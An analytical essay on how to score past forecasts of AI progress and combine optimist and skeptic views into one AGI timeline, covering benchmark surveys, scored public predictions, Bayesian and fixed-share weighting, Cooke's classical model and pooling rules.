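A median date alone doesn't give a log score, because the score requires the probability for 2026. If a researcher thought the breakthrough had the same chance of coming each year until it came, a median of 2054 implies about a 4.5% chance of it coming within two years, and a score of −3.1. A researcher who thought the chance varied from year to year could have scored better or worse.

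The expert panel's forecast of about 20% by 2030 looks better, but its question is narrower than it sounds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve "no" and Mayland will score excellently on it. Todd calls his own 7% for December 2027 "woefully off", but he will also score well if he was answering the panel's question.

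Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) drew only 17 forecasters, whose median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. The AI must work independently and the proof must be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician and an AI produced together wouldn't count. People who want to know what AI can do should read these scores alongside the rules for resolving the questions.

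### Named skeptics and company leaders

Individuals' public predictions are harder to score because most are worded so that they can't be clearly wrong. The same rule can apply to both camps. A prediction counts if it describes something observable and either gives a date or says that it will never happen. It is then a hit or a miss as worded, regardless of what the speaker may have meant. Predictions that use "may" or "might" get no score.

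| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it | Missed |
| Marcus, start of 2025 | No AGI in 2025, and no robot close to a general household helper | Hit |
| Marcus, 2025 | A forecast of the coming breakthroughs in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Missed |
| Nate Silver, 2025 | AI will need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters | Probably missed |
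| Tyler Cowen, 2025 | It will need one or two years | Probably a hit |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will be better than radiologists within five years | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |
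| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | No score |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2025 | Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem | No score |

The forecasts scored here aren't a fair sample of anyone's predictions, because people remember the striking ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent public claims, had resolved five by September. Only one had come true, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Altman's statement about agents, but counting that against him while excusing Hassabis would be unfair. Hassabis's hint was still informative, because AI solved such a problem only a few months after his date, although OpenAI did it first. Mayland says the hint was the biggest influence on his own forecast, which was twice the panel's.

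LeCun claimed that no text explains what happens to the object on the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would fail. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. If he replies that a right answer isn't understanding, then his claim was never testable. Todd quotes Marcus's "pure fantasy" remark, which was about a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Marcus publishes predictions every year, which is more than most experts in either camp do. His successes for 2025 are real but provide little evidence about scaling, since few optimists expected AGI or a robot housekeeper that year. He also predicted that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses. *AI 2027*, the best-known optimistic scenario, likewise describes the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, so the success of this prediction doesn't favor either camp.

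Marcus's bets should be more informative. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2029, but Musk never accepted. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Two of the tasks, learning a new video game within hours and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, look achievable now. But three others are a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, and Brundage can't win without at least one of those. Marcus may therefore win even if AI has advanced much further than he expected, so anyone who uses the bet as evidence should look at the individual tasks.

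The dispute between Silver, a statistician, and Cowen, an economist, is unusually easy to score because both gave dates for the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* tests it with a benchmark of real forecasting questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July 2026 the best AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on that benchmark. He is a forecaster himself and had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans.

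A second test gives a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier. A gap this small could easily be luck, but four of the professionals each beat every AI system. Whether Cowen has already won depends on whether "top human forecasters" means a typical professional or the very best.

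Todd suggests discounting company leaders' forecasts by assuming that whatever they promise in six months will take six to 18. This rule works well for Hassabis. It is also hard to refute, because tripling the timelines means that Musk's 2024 claim can't be judged wrong until the end of 2027, and Hinton's can't until 2031. The rule clearly fails for the million robotaxis, which should have been on the road by about 2024 even with the discount.

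The wrong forecasts on both sides partly resemble the AI Digest results. Company leaders were mostly wrong about cars, hospitals and offices, where a new ability has to work reliably among people and regulations, while LeCun and Marcus were wrong about what a model could do when given a problem.

### What the record tests

The record is strong evidence against the view that benchmark progress would soon stall. Scores on mathematics, programming, security and computer use kept rising, and several groups of forecasters who expected slow progress were wrong by years. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared three months before the jump on MATH, but it was mainly about reliability and truthfulness, which these benchmarks measure poorly.

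But the choice of questions makes the record look better for scaling than questions about all cognitive work would. A forecasting question needs an outcome that everyone can agree on. In AI that usually means a score on a benchmark that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. Designers also tend to start with tests on which current models do badly, and a score of 2% can rise much further than it can fall.

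The evidence on robotics is thin and points the other way. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers to date a long list of milestones. Language then progressed faster than they expected, while robotics and game playing progressed more slowly. None of the exercises above tests a date for AGI, and none has a resolved question about whether an agent can keep learning on the job for months, which is Sutton's main concern. Among company leaders, Musk has already missed a deadline for something close to AGI, while Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027" has a year left.

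The economic evidence so far partly supports both camps. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But revenue has grown much faster than people predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, except on revenue.

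### Why people with short and long timelines scored the same

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged 0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

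One reason is that the later group contained few real skeptics. Even someone with a median of 2031 counted as having a long timeline. Half of all respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the later group must have had dates in the 2030s.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The people with shorter timelines did make bolder benchmark forecasts. Imagine a bold forecaster who is always five points above the survey's median and a cautious one who is always five points below it:

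| | Outcome | Bold forecast (error) | Cautious forecast (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.9% | 93% (12.1) | 83% (2.1) |
| Cybench | 82% | 67% (15) | 57% (25) |
| Total error | | 27.1 | 27.1 |

They tie exactly, although they disagreed on both questions. AI Futures Project staff, who mostly have short timelines, show the same pattern. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench and worst on SWE-Bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress.

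The most important reason is that an AGI date has two parts. If B is the year in which AI masters today's benchmarks and G is the number of years from there to AGI, then

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = B + G$$

Two forecasters with B = 2027 would give identical answers to every benchmark question and earn identical scores, even if one has G = 3 and expects AGI in 2030 while the other has G = 25 and expects it in 2052. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as a real example. He has argued for timelines of several decades because he regards benchmarks as a poor guide to progress towards AGI.

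The AI Futures Project remarks that since forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median forecast for human-level machines was 2030, we would "naively" seem to be on track for 2030. "Naively" is the right word because the same scores are equally consistent with a forecast of 2040, since the survey measured B and the disagreement is largely about G.

### Does short-range accuracy predict long-range accuracy?

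The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that the 2022 tournament would show whose distant forecasts to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about 2100, so choosing the accurate ones wouldn't change the answer. The result doesn't show that they are equally likely to be right about 2100, which nobody can check yet.

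Accuracy on one kind of question seems to carry over more easily to next year's questions of the same kind than to a different subject. Murphy and colleagues cite research on geopolitical tournaments in which the best forecasters stayed accurate over several years, but the questions were of the same kind each time. Superforecasters who had earned the title in geopolitics did worst on AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022.

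The panel's organisers intend to study whether it carries over from one year to ten, so they ask the same people about near and distant dates. More of the 2022 tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

Until then, a good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's benchmark forecasts for the next year or two. For an AGI date, a forecaster should give more weight to records on questions that involve G, such as how much real work agents complete, how fast companies adopt them and what robots can do outside a laboratory. Few such records exist so far. Experts on the panel expect self-driving cars to provide about 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while Mayland, who puts more weight on regulation and manufacturing, expects 2.2%. The share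 was 0.27% in late 2024.

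## Updating the weights without discarding the losing camp

When both camps have given probabilities for the same questions and the questions have resolved, Bayes' rule turns the results into weights. The forecaster multiplies each camp's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales so that the weights add up to 100%. If w is the skeptics' weight, and p_S and p_O are the probabilities the skeptics and optimists gave, the new weight is

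$$w' = \frac{w\,p_S}{w\,p_S + (1-w)\,p_O}$$

Suppose the skeptics start with 30% of the weight and the optimists with 70%. The skeptics gave the outcome that occurred a 0.3 chance, and the optimists gave it 0.7. The skeptics' new weight is (0.3 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), or 15.5%. This update is equivalent to using the log score, because the log odds between the camps change by the difference between their log scores.

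This method limits how far a forecaster can fall behind either camp. If the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the two camps' predictions on each question, the probability the forecaster gives to the whole series of outcomes is at least 30% of the skeptics' probability and at least 70% of the optimists'. The forecaster's total log score can therefore trail the skeptics' by at most 1.20 and the optimists' by at most 0.36, however many questions there are. For N forecasters who start with equal weights, the limit is ln N, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note.

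But the guarantee only compares the forecaster with whichever camp is better over the whole period, so it helps little if one camp is right for six years and the other for the next six. A camp that gives zero probability to something that happens also loses all its weight permanently.

### Cooke's classical model

Many AI forecasts are about quantities, such as next year's revenue or the length of task an agent can finish. The risk analyst Roger Cooke designed his classical model for these. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a set of calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. According to Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, two scores then determine the expert's weight. One is for calibration (C) and the other for information (I), which is higher for narrower ranges:

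$$\text{weight} \propto C \times I$$

An expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If a careful expert answers ten questions, with one answer below her range, one above it and the other eight split evenly around her medians, her score is 0.83. A bolder colleague with three answers below his ranges, three above and four inside scores 0.002. Even if his ranges are twice as informative as hers, she gets about 230 times his weight. Narrow ranges therefore help only an expert who is reasonably calibrated.

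Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of these applications, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and checks them on the rest. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports that when a study of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie was tested this way, the advantage of performance weights shrank but didn't disappear.

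In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi used data from 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 46%. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the benefit came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which an AI survey can do even if nobody has a track record yet. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so a Turing Award is a poor substitute for performance on calibration questions.

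### Paying for useful dissent

Cooke's model scores each expert alone. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measure how much each person improves the group. They score the crowd's average forecast from 0 to 100, remove one person, and score it again. The person's contribution is the average difference over the N questions they answered:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(S_i - S_i^{-j}\right)$$

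Here S is the crowd's score on a question and S⁻ʲ is its score without person j. People with a positive contribution get weight in proportion to it, and everyone else gets none.

For a yes-or-no event, the score is 100 minus 100 times the squared error. Suppose four people say 80% and a dissenter says 30%, so the average is 70%. If the event doesn't happen, the crowd scores 51 with her and 36 without her, so she adds 15 points. If it does happen, the scores are 91 and 96, so she subtracts 5. On average, she improves the crowd's score if she is right more than a quarter of the time. A person who agrees with everyone else changes the average very little and so adds few points, even when the whole crowd is right.

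Budescu and Chen tested the method on forecasts of current events by 1,233 volunteers and on 13 years of economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. The method beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. Chen adds in *Contribution weighted model* that it works best when the crowd contains real expertise, for example after training.

With only two camps, weighting forecasters by their contributions can give the dissenter far too much weight. Suppose that events like the one above happen 70% of the time, so the crowd's average of 70% is right. The dissenter's average contribution is +1 and each of the others' is about +0.06, which gives her 80% of the weight and lowers the combined forecast to 40%. Her dissent improved the average when she had a fifth of the weight, but four fifths is far too much. A safer version uses contributions only to decide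 who stays in the group, then weights those people equally. Here it would keep all five and return the correct 70%.

### Moving a little weight each round

Bayesian updating assumes that if one camp is the better forecaster, it always will be. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dropped that assumption. In their fixed-share algorithm, each forecaster's weight first changes by Bayes' rule. Each forecaster then passes a fixed fraction α of its weight to the others. With two camps, the second step is

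$$w'' = (1-\alpha)\,w' + \alpha\,(1-w')$$

If α is 5%, the skeptics' 15.5% weight from the first example becomes 0.95 × 15.5% + 0.05 × 84.5%, or 19.0%. The table continues that example for six rounds in which the skeptics assigned a probability of 0.3 to what happened and the optimists assigned 0.7. After that, the skeptics assigned 0.7 and the optimists 0.3.

| Round | Skeptics' weight, plain updating | Skeptics' weight, fixed share |
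|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 (pattern reverses) | 0.6% | 21.2% |
| 8 | 1.4% | 39.6% |
| 9 | 3.3% | 59.5% |
| 13 | 50% | 90.0% |

In the plain column, the skeptics' odds start at 3/7 and each of the six rounds multiplies them by 3/7, so they end at (3/7)⁷, or about 1 to 377. Each reversed round multiplies the odds by 7/3, so it takes seven to get back to even. With fixed share, the skeptics' weight never falls far below 8.4%, the level at which they lose as much weight in a round as they receive, and they lead after three reversed rounds.

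Guarding against a reversal with fixed share lowers the combined forecast's total score by 0.20 over the first six rounds, from −2.49 with plain updating to −2.69. If the reversal comes, fixed share makes up that loss within two rounds. Over rounds 1 to 12, fixed share scores −7.11 and plain updating −9.36, which is worse than answering 50% every time (−8.32).

If the reversal never comes, the forecaster's extra log loss settles at about 0.05 per round. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) gives a bound that implies a maximum of −ln(1 − α) per round, or 0.051 here. After 50 rounds without a reversal, the extra loss would total about 2.4, so the forecaster would have given the actual series of outcomes roughly a tenth of the probability that plain updating gave it.

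Choosing α means estimating how often the better camp changes. An α of 5% means about once in 20 rounds. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to tune α automatically, but a handful of rounds provides too little data for that to help much. The forecaster also has to define a round. A fixed period, such as six months, makes more sense than a single question, because ten benchmark results in one week shouldn't count as ten chances for the better camp to change.

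Fixed share is useful here because the better forecaster can change over time. Optimists may do better while developers have plenty of tasks that a program can check, and skeptics may do better once progress depends on work that only people can judge. But whether an ingredient is missing doesn't change every few years, so fixed share doesn't justify keeping weight on the losing side of that question. A forecaster should still keep some weight there, because they may have misread the evidence.

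### Questions that share a cause

The most common misreading is to treat correlated results as independent. Across the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, domain experts assigned the actual outcomes about 65 times as much probability as superforecasters did, multiplying across questions. A forecaster who started with equal weights on the two groups and updated on that ratio would cut the superforecasters' weight to 1.5%. But if all four errors came from one mistaken belief about the pace of progress, they are closer to a single observation. Updating only on the typical ratio for one question, 2.8, would leave the superforecasters with a weight of 26%.

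AI results often share a cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, seemingly because of reasoning models. Anyone who didn't foresee reasoning models would have been wrong on all three.

One repair is to group questions by likely cause before looking at the results, and to count each group as roughly one question. Another is to shrink the evidence with the earlier formula for the effective number of independent opinions, n_eff, applied to questions instead of people. If r is the typical ratio p_S/p_O, the update becomes

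$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times r^{\,n_{\text{eff}}}$$

If the average correlation ρ between errors on different questions is 0.6, the six rounds in the example count as only 1.5 independent rounds. The skeptics then end up with 10.7% of the weight instead of 0.3%, even without fixed share. Any value chosen for ρ is a guess, including the zero implicit in plain updating.

### Forecasts without a number

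Bayes' rule needs a probability, and many prominent forecasts don't include one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says it is unclear what probability Anthropic assigned to its prediction, since phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50% while other statements are weaker. If the prediction fails, Anthropic's weight should be multiplied by 0.45 before rescaling if "we expect" meant 55%, but by 0.05 if it meant 95%, a ninefold difference.

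The best way to handle a vague prediction is to ask the speaker for a probability before the result is known. If the speaker won't give one, the forecaster can calculate the update using the highest and lowest probabilities the wording could reasonably mean, and make only the change that both support. Someone from the speaker's own camp should choose those two probabilities, because opponents tend to read more confidence into a failed prediction than the speaker intended. The same applies to a skeptic who says that something "will never work".

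### Updating on the wrong claim

Weighting forecasters by their benchmark forecasts can also misplace weight, since someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to arrive late. Budescu and Chen warn more generally that weighting by performance can give a few people too much influence when the test questions differ from the question of interest.

Forecasters should keep one weight for the skeptics as benchmark forecasters and another for their claim that AGI needs a missing ingredient. Suppose skeptics gave a high score on a mathematics test a 30% chance and optimists gave it 70%. If the score is high, a forecaster should use those probabilities to update how much to trust each camp about next year's scores. To update the claim, the forecaster should instead ask how likely the high score was if the claim is true and how likely if it is false. Those probabilities might be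 50% and 60%, because a system could master mathematics and still lack something AGI needs. If both weights start at 30%, six such results would reduce the skeptics' weight as benchmark forecasters to 0.3% and the claim's weight to 12.6%.

A skeptic could easily abuse this distinction by declaring after every surprise that the result had nothing to do with the real claim. Both camps should therefore give the two conditional probabilities in advance, and a claim that makes every result equally likely should gain no weight from any of them.

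### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts since 2025 are an example of updating in public. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* also covers earlier forecasts by its members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and explains why they changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, and he moved it to about 2050 in July 2022 after underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The table covers the revisions since they published *AI 2027*.

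| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The models behind *AI 2027* |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No large jump in progress, corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress behind the scenario, early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
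| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration |

News reports made the first reversal look larger than it was. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the *AI 2027* scenario in the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later. Several newspapers compared the new medians with that year instead of the old medians.

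The lengthening in summer 2025 came while AI progress was speeding up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, whose assessment Kokotajlo broadly shared, estimated that time horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. But Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump, to a horizon of about eight hours by August, and it hadn't happened. Under Bayes' rule, fast progress can count against a hypothesis that predicted even faster progress.

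AI Futures Project then replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The revision turned out to be in the wrong direction. According to Lifland and colleagues, in August 2026 even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as METR's assessment implied in November.

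Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for an AI able to replace a company's human researchers. That is a proper update if the model is sound, but the model also became less credible because it had given this outcome a probability under 4%. If it started with the same weight as a rival model that gave the outcome 20%, its weight would drop from 50% to 17% or less. They also looked at several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and tried to work out why their model had failed, but reached no firm conclusion.

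*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) combined three methods, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on revenue. All three gave similar dates for the automation of coding, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Some extra confidence is reasonable, but the results may be correlated because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

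The revisions also came in two runs, with dates only getting later between April 2025 and January 2026 and only getting earlier after that. If forecasters use all their evidence at once, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change. Some of the early drift was automatic, since a median moves later when time passes without AGI, and two runs are too few to prove much. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November revisions were in the right direction but that people should have made many of them months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

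In January 2026, after timelines had lengthened for a year, a forecaster might have dropped the hypothesis that AI research would be automated by 2027, and would then have had to restore it from zero ten months later. Lifland avoided the opposite mistake of dropping long timelines. In August he gave the automation of coding a 50% chance by January 2030 but left 10% for dates after October 2070, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo left only 10% for dates after April 2030. If coding isn't automated by April 2030, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, Lifland will have given that outcome nearly five times as much probability as Kokotajlo, and the odds between their forecasts should shift toward Lifland's by the same factor.

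## Combining the camps into one timeline

After choosing weights, a forecaster still needs a formula for combining the camps' probabilities, and the choice of formula can change the result as much as the weights do. If the optimists have 70% of the weight and give AGI by the end of 2035 a 60% chance, while the skeptics have 30% and give it 5%, common formulas produce combined probabilities from 23% to 60%.

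### Pooling rules

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.435$$

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead. A probability of 60% has log-odds of 0.405 and one of 5% has log-odds of −2.944, so the average is

$$0.7 \times 0.405 + 0.3 \times (-2.944) = -0.600$$

which is 35% as a probability. Extremizing multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above one before converting them back. A factor of two gives −1.20, or 23%.

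A forecaster could also take the median expert's answer, which here is 60% because the optimists hold more than half the weight. The median would stay at 60% even if the skeptics changed their 5% to 50% or to zero.

The last column of the table gives the weight that skeptics would need in a linear pool to produce the same number.

| Rule | AGI by 2035 | Equivalent weight on skeptics |
|---|---|---|
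| Median expert | 60% | 0% |
| Linear pool | 43.5% | 30% |
| Logarithmic pool | 35% | 45% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by two | 23% | 67% |

So a forecaster can spend weeks deciding that the skeptics deserve 30%, and then more than double that figure by accident.

The logarithmic pool favors the skeptics here because it responds strongly to probabilities near zero. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) illustrates this with two forecasts, one of which is 10%. Lowering the other from 1% to 0.1% reduces the linear average only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but it reduces the logarithmic pool from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who wrote 0.1% had good reasons for not writing 1%, but a serious weakness if they were just being emphatic.

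Averaging dates is riskier than any of these. If the optimists' median is 2033 and the skeptics' is 2070, the weighted average is 2044. If the skeptics' median is 2170 instead, the average jumps to 2074, even though their forecast for the next decade may be unchanged. Very late dates can distort an average far more than this. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. According to Adamczewski, their median answer was 70 years and their mean was 784,000 years.

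### When extremizing makes sense

A good argument for extremizing is that forecasters may hold different evidence. If two researchers start at 50% on a question, run independent experiments, and each end up at 70%, someone who knew both results should multiply the odds. 7/3 times 7/3 is about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%, which leaves out the evidence from one experiment. In log-odds, the right answer is the sum of the two forecasts, which is twice their average. For n people with independent evidence, the factor is n, and it shrinks towards one as their evidence overlaps.

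Optimists and skeptics mostly don't meet this condition, because they have seen the same charts and disagree about how to interpret them. In the example, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% if the optimists' model of AI is right and 5% if the skeptics' is. The rules of probability then require a forecaster who is 70% sure of the optimists' model to say 43.5%. Reporting 35% instead would lower this forecaster's expected log score by 0.014, and reporting 23% would lower it by 0.10.

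Extremizing can also move the forecast in the wrong direction. It pushes a forecast away from 50%, which was right for the two researchers because they started there. But few experts would have started at 50% for AGI by 2035. Suppose they all started at 10%, and their evidence has since raised the average to 35%. Doubling that shift in log-odds gives 73%. The same factor of two therefore gives 23% if the experts started at 50% and 73% if they started at 10%, and nobody recorded where they started.

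Extremizing a whole timeline around 50% lowers the cumulative probabilities before the median date and raises those after it. This narrows the range of likely arrival dates for AGI, which is strange when the two groups of experts disagree about the date.

Extremizing can still help within a camp, because its members may hold different pieces of the answer. One optimist may have studied chip supply, another algorithms, and a third how companies use agents. It makes sense to pool each camp's forecasts first, with an extremizing factor slightly above one if the evidence is varied, and then combine the camps linearly. If a skeptic has an experiment that the optimists haven't seen, though, it is best to show it to them and ask for their forecasts again.

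### What these choices did to a real survey

AI Impacts asked each respondent for three points on a timeline, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged everyone's curves. Some respondents estimated when every task would be automated, and others estimated when every occupation would be. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, making different choices at each step. The table compares the usual method with Adamczewski's.

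| Question | Combined by | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The famous 2047 forecast comes from the top row. The bottom row adds the occupations question, replaces the mean with the median, and fits more flexible curves to the answers. The median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, which made the forecast more confident. Adamczewski thinks that using the median changes the numbers a lot, and has very little confidence that it is an improvement. Its main attraction was convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates.

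A single timeline can hide how divided a field is. When asked how likely machines were to be able to do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave answers near zero and many near 100%, with few in between. The median of such answers depends mostly on which cluster is larger. The mean also reflects the minority's view, which is why the occupations row reaches 80% only in 2843. Even for the year 2500, a sizeable minority thought full automation was far from certain. The 2843 date correctly reflects that many of the experts were unconvinced, though a planner may find it useless.

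The logarithmic pool couldn't be used on the raw answers because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones avoids this, but the result then depends on the replacement values. On these data, the ordinary mean gave roughly the same result as a logarithmic pool with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%.

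The fitted curves barely affected the totals, even though some fit badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The form of the question mattered more, and no pooling rule can remove its effect. The typical respondent said 20 years when asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better, but gave a 30% chance when asked how likely this was within 20 years.

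Adamczewski also recommends showing how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. This disagreement is different from the uncertainty within each person's own forecast. For example, assuming that most of the expert panel agree this century that AGI exists, the typical member saw about an even chance of that happening between 2039 and 2065.

A linear pool contains both, and a forecaster can separate them. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability P is P(1 − P), which for the 43.5% forecast is 0.246. It splits as follows:

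$$0.246 = \underbrace{0.7(0.60)(0.40) + 0.3(0.05)(0.95)}_{\text{within camps: } 0.182} + \underbrace{0.7(0.3)(0.60-0.05)^2}_{\text{between camps: } 0.064}$$

Disagreement between the camps accounts for 26% of the total uncertainty over 2035. Settling the scaling dispute would still leave about three quarters of that uncertainty, mainly because the optimists are so unsure of their own forecasts.

### Mixing hypotheses instead of camps

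Pooling the camps' forecasts has one more flaw, which is that each camp has already allowed for the possibility that it is wrong. An optimist's 60% might come from being 80% sure that the present approach is enough, with a 70% chance of AGI by 2035 if it is and 20% if it isn't. A skeptic's 5% might come from being 10% sure, with chances of 32% and 2%. Someone who gives these two people weights of 70% and 30% has in effect put the probability that the present approach is enough at

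$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

and not at 70%. They have also mixed the skeptic's guess about how fast scaling would work with the optimist's, and may not have wanted to.

A mixture forecast keeps these judgments apart. Let p be the probability that the present approach suffices. Then

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = p\,F_{\text{scaling}}(t) + (1-p)\,F_{\text{missing}}(t)$$

where each F is a timeline that assumes one answer to the dispute. The forecaster can ask optimists and skeptics alike for both timelines. A skeptic may know a great deal about how long a new architecture takes to mature, and an optimist may know how long the next two scale-ups will take.

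The missing-ingredient timeline needs a model, because nobody can extrapolate a trend for a discovery. The simplest one assumes a constant yearly rate r at which someone finds the ingredient, followed by a delay of d years while developers build it into a working system. If T is the number of years after the end of 2026, then for T greater than d

$$F_{\text{missing}} = 1 - e^{-r(T-d)}$$

Without the delay, a rate of 4% a year gives a 33% chance within ten years and a median wait of 17 years. A rate of 8% gives a 55% chance and a median wait of nine years. Both waits fit the record of past AI disputes, in which unfashionable methods took two to 23 years to be shown to work. A three-year delay roughly matches the time from the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to GPT-3.

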